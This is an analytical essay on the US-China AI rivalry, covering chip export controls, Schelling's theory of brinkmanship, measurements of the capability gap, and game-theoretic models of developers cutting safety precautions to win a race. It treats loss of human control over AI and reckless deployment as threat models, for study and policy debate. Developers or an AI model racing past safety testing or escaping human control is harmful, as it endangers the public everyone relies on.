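# Could the US-China AI rivalry lead to technological brinkmanship and global polarisation?

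## What does the argument say?

The world's leading artificial intelligence companies are in the United States and China, and the two governments now compete over the technology. The United States restricts the sale of advanced computer chips to Chinese buyers. China has responded by building up its own chip industry and restricting the supply of minerals that Western manufacturers need. Politicians and company heads, especially in the United States, often describe the contest as a race.

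Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in *MIT Technology Review* on 21 January 2025 that competition on its current path was leading both countries towards "technological brinkmanship", isolation and polarisation. In the essay, "There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race", they said this competition threatened both international peace and the potential benefits of AI.

Both authors know the industry from the inside and earn their living in it. Graylin is a technology executive and investor. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's profile, *Alvin W. Graylin*, lists more than 35 years of work between the US and China, senior posts at HTC, Intel, IBM and Trend Micro, four start-ups and investments in over 100 young firms. While at HTC, a Taiwanese electronics maker, Graylin oversaw start-up programmes in Beijing and Shenzhen, according to IVRHA's speaker biography, *Alvin Wang Graylin*.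 Triolo spent more than 25 years in the US government analysing China's rise as a technology power. Now a partner at DGA Group, a Washington consultancy, Triolo advises technology and finance clients on political and regulatory matters in China and elsewhere, according to the firm's profile, *Paul Triolo*. Triolo's clients include several AI companies, according to Open to Debate's *Paul Triolo*.

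Firms that sell to China lose money from the restrictions the two authors oppose, so the argument suits some of the people they work with. That doesn't make it wrong. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a later restatement of the argument, Graylin points out that the loudest believers in a decisive race are AI companies and their investors, who also stand to gain, through lighter regulation and more public money.

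### Chips, compute and export controls

The dispute centres on frontier models, AI models at or near the highest level of general ability reached so far. A developer trains such a model by having computers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model's output fits an enormous body of data. Using the trained model to answer users' questions is called inference. Training and inference both require computing power, called compute, and most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once.

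Nvidia and AMD, the American firms best known for these chips, design them and pay another company, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. TSMC started in 1987 to make other firms' chips and sell none of its own, so customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor. A plant for the most advanced chips now costs tens of billions of dollars, and the share of chips that come out working rises with practice. The manufacturer with the most orders could therefore afford each new generation and got better at making it, while most of its rivals gave up or fell behind. TSMC has begun to build plants abroad, but *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo's essay in The Cairo Review from later in 2025, still described production of the most advanced AI hardware as concentrated in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory.

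A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that one country or a few firms control and can close to others. Governments usually close one with an export control, a rule that forbids selling a technology to certain buyers abroad or requires a licence for the sale. In October 2022, the United States introduced its first sweeping controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools for China. The rules applied beyond American territory and drew in Japan and the Netherlands, which both have important makers of chip equipment. They also set performance limits, which chipmakers can design around. Nvidia built a weaker chip, the H20, to fit under the limit for the Chinese market, but in April 2025 the US government stopped its sale there too. The H20 was useful mainly for inference, so by then the controls had moved from training models to running them.

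### The argument in five steps

The 2025 essay is short and doesn't number its claims. Put in order, they run like this:

1. Leaders treat AI as a security contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss.
2. Each side takes measures that it regards as defensive and the other regards as hostile.
3. Both come to accept growing danger, which is the technological brinkmanship of the essay.
4. Ties between the two AI sectors break, and other countries come under pressure to choose a camp.
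5. Peace suffers, and people lose benefits that AI could have brought.

Graylin and Triolo do argue for the claim about leaders. They describe American policymakers bent on winning, AI companies that took up the theme of beating China, and a common assumption that war over Taiwan is coming. Much other evidence supports the American half of the claim. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental tasks. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would dominate, and how they settled on chips as the way to slow China down.

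There is much less evidence for the claim about China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. If they are right, the argument's first step describes the US government well but China's only in part.

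The essay supports its claim about defensive measures with a real sequence of events, in which American chip rules were followed by a Chinese drive for self-sufficiency. This sequence only loosely fits what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which one state acts to make itself safer, a second state feels less safe and responds, and both may end up worse off than when they started.

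American officials designed the chip rules to slow Chinese AI, so Beijing had good reason to see them as a threat. This differs from the textbook case, in which the second state misreads a precaution as a threat.

In the rest of the essay, Graylin and Triolo mostly assert their claims without arguing for them. They say the competition leads to technological brinkmanship, but they do not define the term or give an example of either government taking a risk it would otherwise have refused. They likewise assert that isolation and polarisation are to be expected. Triolo gave some of the missing explanation in The Cairo Review. As companies get close to AGI, he argues, neither government can be sure how close the other is, and that uncertainty could lead either one to consider a cyberattack or a physical attack on the other's data centres.

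The steps also depend on each other less than their order suggests. A chip embargo breaks commercial ties even without brinkmanship, so isolation could advance far without a crisis.

Alongside this chain, Graylin and Triolo claim that the graver threat comes from extremists, criminals and other non-state groups that turn advanced AI into a weapon. Graylin repeats the reasoning in the later piece, arguing that states fear reprisals and escalation, whereas hackers and terrorists would not hesitate. But if fear of reprisal restrains Washington and Beijing, it should also restrain them from the reckless conduct that the chain predicts. The two claims are compatible only if states that want to avoid a disaster can still cause one by accident. Within months, Triolo ranked the dangers differently, calling misunderstanding and escalation between the two governments the primary risk around AI development.

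Others had made much of this case before Triolo. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, called the race framing wrong and counterproductive, asked what the goal of the race was, and urged talks with China and Russia on AI in nuclear command. Their reasons were partly the opposite of Triolo's. They thought an arms race made little sense because they expected AI to improve existing weapons only incrementally for the foreseeable future. By 2025, Triolo was treating AGI as apparently within reach and saw a race as dangerous for that reason. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, came closer to Triolo's view, warning that us-versus-them talk wins government support at home but gives China a reason to join a risky race. From the Chinese side, Xiao likewise argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the language of a race is reshaping how both countries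 understand their relationship.

### How brinkmanship works

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) explained how countries that want to avoid a war can stumble into one, and why they might deliberately risk one. A country can more credibly threaten to risk nuclear war over a modest dispute than to start one, because starting one would ruin the country itself. Schelling's example is two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will ignore the threat. If the first starts rocking the boat, the danger is immediate, and the rocker only has to accept a small chance of drowning.

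Brinkmanship here means the "deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", a risk that its creator does not fully control. Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery towards the chasm. Two people are roped together on the slope, and neither knows exactly where they will lose their footing.

A sensible government might risk disaster rather than back down, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose it would lose 10 by backing down and 1,000 in a disaster, in any unit. Suppose also that it expects the rival to yield if it holds out a little longer, but that holding out adds a probability *p* of disaster. Standing firm then has an expected loss of 1,000 × *p*, compared with a certain loss of 10 from backing down, so it is the better choice as long as *p* is below 1%. If the government thinks the rival is only 50% likely to yield, and will back down itself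 if the rival doesn't, the limit drops to about 0.5%.

But the rival can make the same calculation. If each side wrongly expects the other to yield in the next round, and each round adds a 0.9% risk of disaster, then each decision to hold out passes the test. After 20 rounds, the chance of disaster has reached about 16.5%, which is an expected loss of about 165 to avoid a loss of 10.

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, stressed that estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective. A leader who puts the loss from disaster at 100 will tolerate a risk of nearly 10%, while one who puts it at 100,000 will tolerate no more than 0.01%.

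The standard historical case of brinkmanship is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when President Kennedy blockaded Cuba to force the Soviet Union to remove its nuclear missiles. In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) model the crisis as a contest in which both sides hold out while the danger mounts, and they describe the risks they calculate as "frighteningly high". By 25 October the Soviet leadership had privately decided to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, but it also agreed to look for a better deal. The American navy was enforcing the blockade gently, which seems to have encouraged Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, to ask for the removal of American missiles from Turkey as well. While the Soviet government held out for better terms, a missile brought down an American spy plane over Cuba, and Washington planned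 an air strike for the start of the following week.

One important difference between AI development and the 1962 stand-off is that waiting was safe in 1962, provided the other side waited too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) states the nuclear logic as a formula, in which a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π, where *I* is the cost of acting, *D* the cost of disaster and π the probability that the strike disarms the enemy. This threshold rises with *D*, so a worse war gives each side more reason to hold back. With *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, the prize has to exceed 1,020 if the strike has a one-in-two chance of working, and 9,100 if it has a one-in-ten chance.

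In the same paper's model of a race to AGI, *D*, the harm from a catastrophe, gives a developer no reason to wait, however large it is. The model assumes that if one developer waits, its rival will go ahead with an equally dangerous system, so waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely. The result depends on this assumption. If a pause by one side leads the other to slow down, or if two hurried developers are more dangerous than one, then waiting does make a catastrophe less likely, and *D* affects the decision again.

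### Three forms of technological brinkmanship

Graylin and Triolo's phrase covers at least three different dangers, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Unsafe development means that companies or governments skip tests, or release systems they do not understand, because they fear falling behind. Both sides then risk an accident or the loss of human control over AI. Rendall and colleagues single out loss of control as the risk that earlier arms races did not have. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Schelling's theory fits this form worst, because a laboratory that cuts its testing short is not making a demand of anyone, and its rival may never find out. Both sides accept the danger as a by-product, and neither can end it by conceding a disputed point.

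A military crisis is the form of brinkmanship closest to Schelling's. One government threatens or attacks, the other must yield or raise the stakes, and both risk war between nuclear powers. In Triolo's example, Beijing believes American companies are nearing AGI with chips made in Taiwan, so it moves against the island when it otherwise would not have. Rendall and colleagues add that such a crisis could be hard to manage because nobody can count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, so each government may conclude that it would win.

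Economic coercion works by withholding goods. The United States withholds advanced chips, and China withholds critical minerals and rare earths. The harm is certain and immediate, and the government that imposes it can usually adjust it. Schelling regarded a steady weekly loss as roughly equivalent to a small weekly risk of disaster, so the bargaining is similar in both cases, with each side waiting for the other to tire of the losses. The likely worst case of economic coercion is far milder, closer to idle car factories than to a nuclear exchange. But it can still contribute to a military crisis, because every restriction on chips made in Taiwan changes the island's value to both governments.

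## Are the United States and China in a race that one side can win?

American officials have defined winning the AI race with China in at least two ways. The congressional commission that called for a Manhattan Project in 2024 defined it as reaching AGI. The Trump administration defined it differently. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by Transformer, opens by describing the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction.

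Second place is worth very little if the winner gains a technology that brings lasting power over everyone else, but in a competition for market share, the runner-up still has a good business and can compete again the next year. The Action Plan's measures suit a competition for market share: fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, pressure against AI laws in individual states, and more government purchases of AI, especially for defence.

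In 2026 the Trump administration described the AI race with China both as nearly won and as too dangerous to lose. A podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), plays clips in which President Trump says "We are leading China by a lot" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially". In a third clip, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the US "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

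These statements don't contradict each other, since a leader can sensibly worry about losing its lead. But they mean that good and bad news support the same policy. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Democratic leader in the Senate spoke of a "Sputnik moment", as Liu and Widder (2026) recount in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*. Later that year, when government testers found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced through NIST, the federal standards agency, that "American AI dominates" and promised continued US leadership.

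### What China is racing for

In 2017, China's government set a target of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer dates American fears of losing a race from that year. But China's later AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, aims to put AI to work across industries to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also has not gathered the country's compute into one programme, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would probably require.

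In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that China is running several races of its own: to make models efficient, to get people and companies to use them, and to build AI into machines such as cars and robots. On the Brookings podcast, Chan called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Companies' spending plans fit this account. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest $650 billion in 2026 alone.

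Chan attributes China's focus on factories rather than AGI partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. A government short of chips might focus on factories only until it can pursue AGI. Some Chinese companies already talk about AGI and are still developing frontier models. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Chan also compares one Chinese programme to the Manhattan Project, but that programme's goal is a self-sufficient chip industry.

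R. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared on the podcast with Chan, agrees that "race" is too simple a word. But he thinks the idea has deeper roots in China, where a political and economic imperative drives it, than in the United States, where it often serves to justify policies after the fact. His view counts against the claim that Americans invented the race. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that Chinese companies compete with American ones at the frontier and the Chinese government competes hard in chips and applications, but there is little sign that the government is racing for AGI.

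### A story that could make itself true

Companies with opposite interests invoke the race to support their positions. Anthropic has used it to argue for tighter controls on chips, while Nvidia has argued against them on the grounds that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The website said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Action Plan and cited the contest to argue for relaxing copyright rules on training data. Transformer, which collected these cases, also repeats a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a claim that one official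 concluded was a sales pitch.

Still, the rivalry can be real even if companies exploit it. American labs have also lobbied against open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies lead in these models, and Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, argued in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the labs would have little reason to lobby unless they saw a serious competitor.

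Even an exaggerated story can change what the other side does. In Werner's account, American companies tell their government that whoever leads in AI will dominate for good, and Chinese leaders hear this too. If they believe it, the logical response is to catch up by any means or stop the leader. Americans will take either response as proof that the race was real.

China could have reason to launch a crash AI programme even if its leaders thought permanent subordination to the United States unlikely. Suppose they judged subordination to be 20 times as bad as the burden of a programme that would prevent it. The programme would then be worthwhile if they saw more than a 5% chance of subordination without it. US leaders could reason the same way about China.

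Liu and Widder find a similar loop in how officials talked about DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained a strong model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American rules, and American politicians used the result to call for more rules. Chinese state media took the same model as proof that the blockade had failed and that Chinese firms should innovate on their own.

The prophecy has at least partly come true in chips. Chan says that American restrictions kicked China's old ambition to build its own chip industry "into high gear". By 2025 Chinese firms supplied nearly 41% of China's AI chips, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more of that market before 2023. But Beijing had held this ambition for decades and had set ambitious targets in 2014, so some of this would have happened anyway. Edelman wonders whether American pressure gave economic nationalists in Beijing the upper hand, but concedes that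 "we may never know".

The prophecy seems unfulfilled so far for AGI. No Chinese project of the kind Altman reportedly warned about nine years ago has come to light. But talk of a race may already have done subtler damage. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a July 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the opening line of the Action Plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

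### How large is the gap?

Graylin and Triolo wrote in January 2025 that the gap in capability between the two countries had "essentially disappeared". Stanford University's 2026 AI Index appears to support this claim. Business Today (2026) reports that the index describes the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026.

Futurism notes that that percentage comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. The zero point is arbitrary, so only the difference in points between two models is meaningful, and a percentage is hard to interpret. If the leader has 1,500 points, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and the leader should win about 56% of its match-ups with the runner-up. So people only slightly preferred the American model's answers.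 Their votes are weaker evidence of how the models compare on long, difficult jobs, where an answer can look good and be wrong.

The gap is larger on harder tests. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science, reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from exam research, in which each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures. V4's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The best American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, had roughly twelve times V4's odds of solving a given task.

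DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a widely used set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private programming test that CAISI built, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or not, and they choose which scores to publish. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results.

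CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but the research group Epoch AI gets a similar figure from its own index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. By that measure, the gap never came close to disappearing, even in January 2025.

Even "months behind" has several meanings. Because models improve in jumps, an analyst has to choose whether to count back to the American model just above the Chinese one, count back to the one just below it, or compare two smoothed trend lines, as the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The choice can change the estimate a lot. In early 2026, Epoch AI found the best open-weight models four months and 8 index points behind the best closed ones. But it also finds that the frontier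 has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gap is about seven months.

The gap narrowed in the middle of 2026 and then widened. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Kimi K3 followed in July, and experts could not agree on what it meant:

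- Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought the gap had shrunk to weeks, as Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported.
- The newsletter Interconnects suggested three to five months.
- Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six and added that "the months are denser now", meaning that the frontier moves further in each one.

K3 did worse on hacking, where a lead has obvious military value. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the latest frontier models.

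In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap between US and Chinese AI at around 3%, the lowest on record. But *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reported that on 8 December no Chinese model ranked in the top ten of the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47 points, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

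That gap was 4 points in January, but the two figures aren't comparable because Artificial Analysis has since given more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model carries out by itself. It is harder to dismiss the latest change, in which the top American score rose by 7 points and the top Chinese score by 1 in little more than a month.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put Chinese models' possible lag at up to nine months. Some Chinese commentators accept that the gap is real. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quotes an industry expert who says it "could persist for quite some time". Tao also cites a CNBC report that tighter limits on access to chips and to American models' outputs could widen the gap through 2027.

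The 2025 claim was roughly right about which answers people like, but wrong about the hardest work. As of December 2026, six to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the lag between released models.

### Could a small lead become permanent?

Being nine months ahead could matter much more in AI than in most industries if the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. This view of AGI took hold among President Biden's officials, along with the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly.

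The reasoning is that AI progress is limited by how many people design experiments, write code and interpret results, and by how fast they work. If AI takes over this work, each better model speeds up the search for the next one.

A made-up example shows why that could matter. Suppose the follower is always six months behind and capability doubles every six months. The leader then always has twice the follower's capability. Now suppose instead that the first doubling takes 12 months, the next six, the next three, and so on, because better AI does the research faster. With the follower still six months behind, the leader has twice the follower's capability in month 18, about three times as much in month 21, and about nine times as much a little after month 23.

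AI appears to be doing more of the work of developing AI. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its own model, Claude, has risen from under 1% to 26%. At OpenAI, AI agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 working days per researcher per day, up from 0.5. It is less clear that progress speeds up with each generation of models. The pace on Epoch AI's index rose from 6 points a year to 14 with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, then held steady, so it looks like a one-time increase so far.

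Ideas also spread between the two countries, and Werner argues that methods leak so readily that Chinese labs probably know about as much as American ones about how to build the best models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions against dozens of strong Chinese developers, so the failure of any one Chinese lab would do little to decide the race. But the spread of ideas keeps the race close only if it outpaces progress at the frontier. A four-month delay hardly matters if capability doubles every year, but it matters a great deal if capability doubles every month. Chan notes that American companies have also become more secretive about their best research.

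A follower can copy models as well as ideas. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all accused others of doing this on a large scale. Chan thinks distillation helps only up to a point and can't explain all of China's progress. It also requires access to the better model's outputs, so if a company kept its best model for internal research, rivals would have to steal the model itself. Werner doubts that a private company could fully prevent theft, even with government help.

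Putting AI to use also takes time. Edelman argues that power comes from spreading the technology through an economy and from a few narrow military uses, rather than from topping a benchmark. China is well placed to spread it. More than 700 million people there had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate that Tao cites, and Chan expects China's huge manufacturing base to give it an edge in robotics. Those who believe in a decisive advantage can reply that a superintelligence would find much faster ways to deploy itself. That may be true for software and cyberattacks, but it is less plausible for factories and armies.

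Hardware also limits growth, because AI can rewrite a program in minutes but chip plants and power stations take much longer to build. Suppose that in the accelerating example, a chip shortage stops everyone at eight times the starting level. The leader reaches that level in month 21 and the follower in month 27, so the decisive advantage lasts six months.

One weakness of this argument is that the two countries face different limits. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American lab has more than 36 times DeepSeek's computing power. China has the advantage in electricity. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American data centres wait for grid connections. But extra electricity is of limited use without chips to run on it. Hardware limits therefore make a runaway lead less likely but a moderate American lead more durable.

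For "winner takes all" to hold, then, several things would have to be true together:

1. AI research speeds itself up for long enough to open a huge gap before chips or electricity run short.
2. The leader keeps its methods and its models from rivals during that time.
3. It turns better AI into economic and military power before the others catch up.
4. No rival manages to stop it first.
5. It keeps control of its own AI, since otherwise neither country wins.

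If each of the five conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance of all five being met would be about 17%. The conditions are probably not independent, because very fast self-improvement would make the second and third easier to meet and the fifth harder. The 17% figure is only an illustration, but it is well above the 5% at which a crash programme became worthwhile in the earlier example, so a government can think "winner takes all" unlikely and still decide to race.

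## Does close competition make both sides take more risk?

A developer that spends three months testing a new model gives its rivals three months to catch up. The more it fears losing, the more tempted it is to test less. Its rivals face the same temptation, so all of them may build more dangerous systems than any of them would have built without competition. This is unsafe development, the form of technological brinkmanship that can happen without threats or a crisis.

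### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

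Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. The follower has two options:

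- It can stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − *e*, so staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can undercut the leader. Its own AI then works with a probability just under *s* − Δ, and it values that outcome at 1, so undercutting is worth just under *s* − Δ.

Undercutting is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. A leader that wants to stay in front can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. This matches the rule Armstrong and colleagues give.

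When *e* is 1, the risk of disaster is 80% with a lead of 0.2 and 40% with a lead of 0.6. Halving *e* with a lead of 0.2 cuts the risk from 80% to 60%. The leader can therefore lower the risk by pulling further ahead or by making the follower less afraid of it.

The teams can reach an 80% risk through small cuts in precaution, each a sensible reply to the one before. Suppose *e* is 1, the lead is 0.2, and both teams start with full precautions, a level of 1. The follower can win by dropping to 0.79. The leader gets back in front by dropping to 0.98, and the follower answers with 0.77. The cuts continue until the leader is at 0.2 and the follower is at 0, with no precautions left to cut. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

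In this model, a lead of 1 is just long enough to cover the delay that full precautions would cause. To apply the rule to real developers, one can therefore divide the lead by that delay to get Δ. The American lead over China is about six to nine months. If full precautions took a year, Δ would be between 0.5 and 0.75, and with *e* at 1 the risk would be between 25% and 50%. If they took three months, the leader could take them all and still finish first. Whether a lead is long enough therefore depends on how long the precautions take. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe, so these figures are not a forecast.

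The model's pessimistic result also depends on a high *e*. In a competition for market share, *e* is small, and even a modest lead lets the leader take more care.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when more teams join and when teams know less about each other. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. With µ at 2, their formulas give the following risks of disaster:

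| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk. With five teams, the best two are likely to be closer in capability than if there were only two, and each team is less likely to win without cutting corners. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

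On average, teams take more risk when they know how far ahead or behind they are. A team that knows it is just behind can see that cutting a few precautions would put it in front. Without that knowledge, it can't tell whether a cut would change the result, but it knows the cut would make its own AI more dangerous if it won. Information can also reduce risk, because a team that learns it is far enough behind has no reason to cut precautions, but the added risk in close races outweighs this effect.

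This seems to conflict with Triolo's worry that uncertainty about the other side's progress could lead Washington or Beijing to attack, but the two arguments concern different decisions. Knowing a rival's progress may make a government less likely to attack out of panic and still make a laboratory more likely to cut its testing short. Developers can already see from public benchmarks roughly where they stand, at least for released models, so the real race is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top one.

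### When falling behind is worse than a tie

In the two-team example, a bigger lead never makes the race more dangerous, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found conditions in which it does. They modelled two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. At each step a state can wait or deploy the technology, and a state that knows enough can choose a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without danger, so waiting has a benefit that it lacks in the earlier model.

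A state that has fallen behind its rival may see a gamble as its only chance, while a state that is level has a fair chance of winning safely. Suppose the trailing state is sure to lose if it waits, and that losing counts as a harm of 0.5 and a disaster as a harm of 1. If it deploys its technology now, it has a 30% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and a 59% chance of losing anyway. The expected harm from deploying is 0.11 + 0.59 × 0.5, or about 0.41, which is less than the 0.5 from waiting. If the chance of winning were only 5%, with the same risk of disaster, the expected harm would rise to 0.53 and the state would give up.

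Catching up can make a lagging state more careful. In one of the paper's examples, a state that learns more can build an equally strong version of the technology with a 1% chance of disaster per attempt instead of 11%. Stafford and colleagues compare the two states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they are likely to get caught, and runners who are far behind accept defeat. The worry is a runner who is slightly behind and can still win by cutting a corner.

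The safest gap depends on how good the follower's technology is and how much it hates losing. A close race is safer than a moderate gap when the follower hates losing intensely and its technology gives it a real chance of winning. If it minds losing only moderately, or its technology is poor, it holds back while it is behind, and the risk rises as it catches up. A very large lead is often safest, because the follower stops trying. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before a reckless follower causes a disaster that would hurt both.

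China could plausibly be the close follower in the race model. Its best AI systems are good, it trails by less than a year, and American rules limit its supply of chips. But the follower in the model gambles only if it regards losing as nearly catastrophic, and Beijing's plans to use AI in factories and services suggest that it doesn't yet see the race that way. If Chinese leaders came to believe that second place would be permanent, the situation would become more dangerous even if the gap stayed the same.

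Safety research can also backfire in this model because of risk compensation, the tendency to take more chances when an activity becomes safer. In one example with low enmity, neither state uses the strongest version it can build while that version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster per attempt. Below about 17%, both states deploy it throughout the race. Research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk. Similarly, a partial fix for a dangerous AI model might persuade its developer to release it. Larger improvements reduce the risk, and when enmity is high, even small ones are more likely to help because the states are already using their most dangerous versions.

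Enmity is the only factor that affects safety in the same direction in both models, and more of it never makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should help a follower catch up or help a leader pull away, but caution that reducing hostility between the two may work better than either.

### Buying time with a lead

In both models, a race can be safe if the leader is so far ahead that nobody gains by recklessly overtaking it. Dario Amodei warned in 2017 that a US-China race could lead to safety catastrophes, which is the problem the models describe. He still has that worry, but he now proposes a different remedy, a policy based on the leader having a large lead.

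Anthropic had a first version of its Claude model ready just before ChatGPT appeared and held it back for about six months. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company was unsure whether the model was safe and whether it wanted to start a race. The race started anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By 2024 Amodei was recommending what he called an "entente". As Transformer describes the plan, allied countries would build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could share in the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Otherwise they would face a military strengthened by better AI.

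Amodei linked this lead to safety most clearly in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He argued that if the two countries are level, each has to fear both that the other's AI is unsafe and that the other will use it to dominate, so neither can risk stopping. But if the United States were two years ahead, he said, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making its own AI safe.

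Staying ahead is meant to allow time for precautions, and going faster would use up that time. Amodei therefore also wanted to slow China down by tightening export controls on chips. Laws could then stop the leading Western companies from undercutting one another, though no law could do the same for the US and Chinese governments. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

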